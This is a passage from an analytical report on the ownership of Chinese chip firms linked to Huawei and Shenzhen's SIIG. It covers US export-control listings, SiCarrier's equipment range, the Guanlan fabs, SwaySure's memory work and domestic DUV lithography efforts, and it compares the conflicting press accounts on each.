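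Most of the aliases the US listed for these companies are spelling variants and abbreviations that help exporters recognise a customer. PXW has seven, including PengXinWei, SwaySure has four and Pensun has five. But SiCarrier's six include "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" and "Huawei Starlight Department", so the US government recorded SiCarrier as a company also known as a part of Huawei. It published no evidence for the name, and an alias can come from a single intelligence report or an old supplier record. Even so, this is the most direct official statement of a link between the two.

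The companies' addresses also point to close ties. SwaySure and Pensun both have offices on floors 54 to 56 of the same tower in Longhua district, and PXW and SiCarrier both have addresses in the Zhongke Valley industrial park in Longgang. One would expect such ties between companies with the same backer, whoever controlled them.

The special rule in the last column, known as Footnote 5, extends the licence requirement to certain equipment made outside the United States with American technology or parts. This partly does what SemiAnalysis had asked for. The bureau uses the rule for companies that make advanced chips or might start to, which probably explains why it covers the three fab companies and not SiCarrier, a tool maker. The US government left a large gap by exempting equipment shipped from countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands.

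### SIIG stays off the list

Neither rule names SIIG. There is also no sign that the United States or an allied government had listed it by December 2026, but the two rules are conclusive only for the Entity List as of their own dates.

The December 2024 rule blacklisted two Chinese investment firms, JAC Capital and Wise Road Capital, so being an investor did not in itself protect SIIG. The bureau said the two firms had helped the Chinese government try to buy sensitive chip companies that the United States and its allies needed for defence, in order to move them to China. That case does not fit SIIG, whose known deals were inside China, where it founded companies or bought into them. The bureau could probably still have listed SIIG under the general test of significant risk.

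A listing would also have had little direct effect, since SIIG buys shares and the fabs buy the tools. That could change under a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in September 2025, which extends the controls to any company at least half owned by listed ones. The bureau suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the delay to the trade truce with China.

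The rule extends controls from an owner to its subsidiaries, so the listing of PXW or SiCarrier would not affect SIIG. If the United States listed SIIG and let the rule take effect, the controls would cover every company in which SIIG held at least half the shares, with new companies covered from the day they were founded. They would also cover any majority holdings with no reported tie to Huawei, such as the power-chip maker Founder Microelectronics if SIIG still owns it. Shenzhen could avoid the controls by keeping SIIG's stakes below half or by founding the next fab through another city company.

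## 2025–2026: SiCarrier goes public with its tools and the fabs draw new scrutiny

In March 2025, less than four months after the United States blacklisted it, SiCarrier showed about 30 products at SEMICON China, the country's leading chip-industry fair. Few people outside the industry had heard of the company. TechNode's *Semicon China 2025 the rise of SiCarrier* (2025) describes a press conference with what felt like more than 1,000 people around the company's booth.

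### A tool for almost every step

The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission counted five new SiCarrier machines that work on the wafer itself. The company named them after famous mountains, and TrendForce matched the names to the tool types.

| Tool | Product name | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Epitaxy | Emei | Grows a new layer that continues the crystal of the wafer beneath it |
| Atomic layer deposition | Alishan | Builds a very thin, even film about one layer of atoms at a time |
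| Physical vapour deposition | Putuoshan | Frees atoms from a solid, often a metal, so that they settle on the wafer |
| Chemical vapour deposition | Changbai | Lets gases react at the wafer's surface and leave a solid film |
| Etching | Wuyi | Removes the material that the printed pattern leaves exposed |

Many of SiCarrier's other tools check the wafer between manufacturing steps. TechPowerUp's *Chinese SiCarrier Shows a Complete Silicon Manufacturing Flow* (2025) lists optical inspection, which finds defects; metrology, which measures properties such as film thickness; and electrical testing. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, counted 13 types of equipment. The booth had no lithography machine.

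Most of China's successful tool makers specialise in one or two kinds of machine, as Tom's Hardware points out in *China's SiCarrier challenges U.S. and EU with full-spectrum of chipmaking equipment*. Pan, Zhu and colleagues at Reuters reviewed 92 Chinese patents that SiCarrier and its subsidiary had filed since October 2022. They concluded that the group wanted to supply every machine a fab needs, a far wider range than Naura or AMEC was preparing.

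Some of the tools in that range help fabs make very fine patterns without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. The fabs do this by multi-patterning, which splits one pattern over several rounds of processing. The extra rounds require more etching and deposition, so these fabs need more of the kinds of tools SiCarrier sells. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights told Reuters that the added steps also increase errors and lower yields.

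### How much of it works

Two people told Reuters in May 2025 that most of the range was still in development and not ready for production. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein thought it "nearly impossible" that a company that young had both developed such complex machines and finished testing them with customers.

Inspection and measurement tools seem to be further along. TechInsights' *Inside SiCarrier's Ambitious WFE Roadmap* (2025) reported that some had already succeeded commercially with leading Chinese fabs. Two of the Reuters sources also thought SiCarrier had its best chance with these tools, because no Chinese company dominated the field. They are probably easier to start with, too, because a fab can run a new inspection tool beside an old one and compare results, whereas a faulty etching machine ruins wafers.

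By September 2025 SiCarrier had orders worth more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion), with SMIC among the customers. TrendForce's *China's Chip Tool Maker SiCarrier Reportedly Hits RMB65B Valuation, Secures Billion-Yuan Orders* (2025) relays that figure from the Chinese outlet Jiemian, which cited unnamed sources. It is a large sum for a company that had shown its main products only six months earlier, but less than 4 per cent of the $38 billion that Chinese buyers spent with the five leading suppliers in 2024. The orders are also weak evidence of quality, since some Chinese fabs had bought SiCarrier equipment to show support for a government venture, according to the Reuters sources.

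Other fabs hesitated to buy SiCarrier's tools because of its ties to Huawei. A tool maker adjusts its machines inside the customer's plant and learns the settings the customer uses, which are among a fab's most valuable secrets. Three sources told Pan and colleagues that customers feared these settings would reach Huawei. One said SiCarrier would have to separate from Huawei completely to grow big. Both companies therefore have a commercial reason to play down their ties, as well as American sanctions.

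Huawei told Reuters that it was not affiliated with SiCarrier. Industry executives said SiCarrier had grown out of a Huawei unit that made chip tools, and one source said HiSilicon had lent it several staff. Another link between the companies does not depend on unnamed sources. South China Morning Post's *China's new chip tool champion SiCarrier offers self-reliance hope amid US restrictions* (2025) reported that Li, an executive who presented SiCarrier's inspection tools at the fair, was a Huawei veteran and a current member of its Representatives' Commission, which acts for Huawei's employee shareholders. If "affiliated" means owning shares, Huawei's denial may be accurate, because Li's seat gives Huawei no stake in SiCarrier. But his seat is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two were only supplier and customer.

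### Outside investors

In mid-May 2025 Reuters reported that the Shenzhen government wanted to sell roughly a quarter of a SiCarrier unit for $2.8 billion, which valued the unit at 80 billion yuan ($11 billion). Chinese state companies, state funds and private investors had shown interest. Reuters could not learn the unit's name, but one source said it did not include SiCarrier's lithography assets.

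SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* treats the $2.8 billion as already raised. Jiemian's sources put the valuation at 65 billion yuan in September, so investors may have paid less than the city asked. Jiemian's figure could also be the valuation before the investment. If investors put in 20 billion yuan of new money for a quarter of the company, it was worth 80 billion yuan afterward and 60 billion before, which is not far from 65 billion.

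Accounts of how SiCarrier would spend the money differ more. Reuters's sources said most of it would go to research. SemiAnalysis wrote that the money was going into fabs built for Huawei and staffed by Huawei employees, and that it believes Huawei owns and operates them. Reuters's account is safer to rely on because its sources knew the fundraising plans. SemiAnalysis also put Huawei's tool purchases at over $9 billion, although its 2024 estimates for the network imply about $13 billion over two years. SemiAnalysis may have counted different companies or periods for the two figures.

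Reuters described SiCarrier as owned by the city, which fits company records that listed SIIG as its full owner. Selling a quarter of one unit would leave the city with a clear majority of that unit and would not change its ownership of the parent company.

SiCarrier also expanded into related businesses. It presented industrial software and oscilloscopes (instruments that display fast electrical signals) at a Shenzhen fair in October 2025, according to China Money Network's *New Ke Lai Presents Industrial Software, Oscilloscope Products in Shenzhen Debut* (2025). New Ke Lai is a half-translation of the company's Chinese name, Xinkailai. At SEMICON China in March 2026, SiCarrier appeared only through subsidiaries, TrendForce reported.

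### Three plants in Guanlan

In May 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of three chip plants in Guanlan, a Shenzhen district, where construction had begun in 2022. According to the newspaper, Huawei was building one plant for itself, while SiCarrier and SwaySure ran the other two. Huawei's plant was to make 7-nanometre phone processors and Ascend AI chips, as TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025) recounts. It would be the company's first attempt to make its own high-end chips. The building was nearly finished, but full operation was at least a year away because Huawei planned to rely heavily on untested Chinese tools. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* describes the plant as already operating, which goes further than the original report.

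The newspaper called Huawei the "key player" behind all three sites, based on people familiar with the matter, visits near the sites and satellite images. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China* reproduces that phrase and the article's opening. The images are good evidence of when the plants were built and of their similar architecture, but poor evidence of who runs them. SIIG had backed both SiCarrier and SwaySure, and a common investor could explain the matching buildings as easily as a common operator.

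Huawei denied any connection with the two companies, but the Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production* says Huawei attracted investment for them and shared staff and technology behind the scenes.

SiCarrier, a tool maker, needed somewhere to test its machines on real wafers, and some outside fabs did not want its engineers near their processes. A chip plant next door to SwaySure would help with that, whoever gave the orders.

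### The claim of 11 fabs

That same month, Tsai and Li reported in the DIGITIMES article *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition* that Huawei directly or indirectly controlled seven companies with 11 fabs. They took this from the South Korean outlets The Elec and Quasarzone, which cited unnamed industry insiders. One insider said there was "talk" among factory employees that Huawei ran the plants.

The article counts 11 fabs, but the ones it lists come to 12. It assigns five to Si'En in Qingdao and two each to PXW and Pensun, and cites satellite analysis for three more at SwaySure. That excludes any at Fujian Jinhua, which the article says also runs active production lines. It also claims that at least five of the 11 can make chips below 7 nanometres, including sites of Si'En and SwaySure. Yet at the end of 2024 Si'En was only test-producing 14-nanometre chips, according to Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's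 mission to boost China's tech prowess*. SwaySure makes memory chips, which the industry does not grade on that scale.

Tsai and Li describe PXW, Pensun, SwaySure and Pengjin as wholly owned by SIIG. SIIG's own reports support this only for PXW, and that support dates from 2021. The article cites no share register for the other three. It also mistakenly calls Hubble, which belongs to Huawei, the venture arm of SIIG. This is a serious error in an article about distinguishing the city's holdings from Huawei's, and it makes the other ownership claims less reliable.

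The two accounts also disagree about Guanlan. The Financial Times called a plant there Huawei's, but Tsai and Li's sources said it was probably SwaySure's. The Elec concluded from satellite images that SwaySure had three fabs, one of which reportedly used only Chinese tools from SiCarrier.

Who is right matters because a Huawei plant for 7-nanometre processors would reduce the company's dependence on SMIC, whereas a SwaySure plant would presumably make memory and leave Huawei still waiting for capacity at SMIC. A SwaySure plant would also probably have city money in it. In June 2026 the Financial Times' *Huawei's big comeback tests limits of US chip controls* reported that Huawei had "dedicated manufacturing lines launching this year". This is consistent with the newspaper's earlier account but isn't independent confirmation of it, and a dedicated line can be inside another company's fab.

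### SwaySure and memory for AI chips

In July 2026 the technology site Blocks & Files reported claims that Huawei was building and operating DRAM fabs through a joint venture with SwaySure. TechRadar picked up the story, and ChinaTechNews' *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) reposted it. Huawei denied the claims.

Blocks & Files had drawn on media reports and analysts' posts, and the story repeated the figure of 11 fabs, so it does not independently confirm the earlier accounts. TechRadar considered the American blacklisting the strongest corroboration, but a listing does not establish that Huawei runs SwaySure's fabs. The "joint venture" claim can be checked, since the term normally means a company in which both partners hold shares, but TechRadar named no such company.

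The evidence for technical cooperation is stronger. Sources told Nikkei Asia in 2024 that Huawei's help had been instrumental in SwaySure's rapid progress, and that SwaySure's technology had become similar to that of Taiwan's Nanya, the world's fourth-largest DRAM supplier. Huawei had hired hundreds of engineers with experience at companies such as TSMC and Intel, and it sent teams to its production partners, where they sat in on technical meetings. SwaySure also had its own expertise, having been led earlier by Yukio Sakamoto, a former president of the Japanese DRAM maker Elpida.

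Huawei has reason to want a memory supplier. AI processors spend much of their time waiting for data, and ordinary DRAM cannot deliver it fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivers data faster by stacking DRAM chips close to the processor and linking them to it through a very wide connection. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the US company Micron dominate HBM production. In December 2024 the US government blocked China's access to HBM, so Huawei could have enough Ascend processors but lack the memory to finish the product.

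SwaySure was exploring HBM in 2024, according to Nikkei Asia, and the Financial Times reported that it was researching the stacking technology in 2025. This work is not close to mass production. TechRadar put China's leading memory maker, CXMT, three to four years behind Samsung in HBM, and SwaySure started later than CXMT. New DRAM fabs would give SwaySure chips to stack, but it would still have to learn to stack them at good yields.

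### Yuliangsheng's lithography machine

SiCarrier's best-known affiliate is Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company that began as a SiCarrier spin-off. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machine, which uses a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print smaller patterns. TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025) puts the machine in the 28-nanometre class, with multi-patterning intended to bring it down to 7 nanometres. SiCarrier was a shareholder in Yuliangsheng and was also investing in an early-stage EUV project code-named "Mount Everest".

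A year later, Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu reported in the Financial Times that Huawei was coordinating the wider DUV effort. Lin Qingyuan, a Bernstein analyst, told them that Huawei had "a project management role" (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). The role exists because a fab takes a risk by using an unproven machine, but the maker cannot improve the machine until a fab uses it. Huawei had the money and influence to get fabs to try one. SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's machine, and Huawei was testing it on its own production lines.

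Huawei's money went into the parts China found hardest to make. Its venture arm, Hubble (Habo in some reports), and a Huawei-backed fund called Shenzhen Yuanzhi Xinghuo invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which makes precision optics. Hubble also backed RSLaser, a Beijing developer of light sources. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) reports these investments.

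Yuliangsheng was reportedly using projection lenses from the German company Zeiss for the time being. Zeiss told the Financial Times that it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Industry sources said such lenses might be available on China's second-hand market, so both statements could be true. But if the lenses come from used ASML machines, each new Chinese machine uses up an old ASML one, and output cannot grow far without a Chinese lens.

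Huawei again denied that SiCarrier was an affiliate, according to Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative*. Even if that is true, Huawei could still have a role in the lithography project, because it can invest in lens makers and test a machine without owning any of SiCarrier.

The machine was not ready to replace ASML's either. SMIC was still trying it on simpler chips and relied on ASML's machines for production. The bank UBS estimated that Chinese lithography was at about the level ASML had reached in 2004.

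### Is the Shanghai group making the same machine?

On 27 July 2026, six weeks before the Financial Times article, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that an unnamed state-backed company in Shanghai was making immersion DUV machines. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were to receive them, according to the summary in Reuters' *China begins making homegrown DUV chipmaking tools, The Information reports*.

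A day later, Potkin (2026) reported for Reuters that the company was Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. One unnamed source said Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's long-established lithography company. Corporate and recruitment records list the same address for Aishengna and Yuliangsheng.

Together with the overlap in customers and SMEE's role in both accounts, this makes it likely that the reports concern one programme, and probably one machine. The production figures differ but can plausibly be reconciled. The Financial Times gave a figure of 12 machines from Yuliangsheng by the end of 2026. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered its first five, so 12 was a plausible total for the year. The Financial Times may also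 have counted prototypes, of which Yuliangsheng had several. SMEE's own 28-nanometre system was in the final stage of customer testing in March 2026, and it is unclear from these reports whether it is a separate design.

### SIIG after the tools went public

Corporate records list two shareholders for Aishengna, Shanghai Electric Holding and a subsidiary of Shanghai International Trust, both state-owned. If Yuliangsheng's team now works there, the most strategically important project to come out of SIIG's tool maker, SiCarrier, has moved at least partly into a company owned by another city. SiCarrier may still have its shares in Yuliangsheng, but they are worth less to Shenzhen if the engineers and production are elsewhere.

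Other investors were also providing new money. Hubble and Yuanzhi Xinghuo backed the lithography suppliers, and the planned sale of the SiCarrier unit would bring in outside shareholders. The third phase of the national Big Fund had 344 billion yuan, almost nine times SIIG's total assets at the end of 2022.

SIIG seems to have moved closer to SiCarrier's management. Its 2022 report listed no post at SiCarrier for any of its executives. In 2025 TrendForce, citing China's Securities Times, called Dai Jun SiCarrier's "technology chief" and said Dai was also a supervisor of the Big Fund's second phase and a director of SMIC. SIIG's chairman has the same name, and the other two posts match SIIG's investments, so this is almost certainly the same person. The title is probably a mistranslation of "head of SiCarrier Technologies", since Dai is a former Shenzhen SASAC official. If its chairman heads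 the company, SIIG would have a formal say in how SiCarrier is run, even if engineers from Huawei made the technical decisions.
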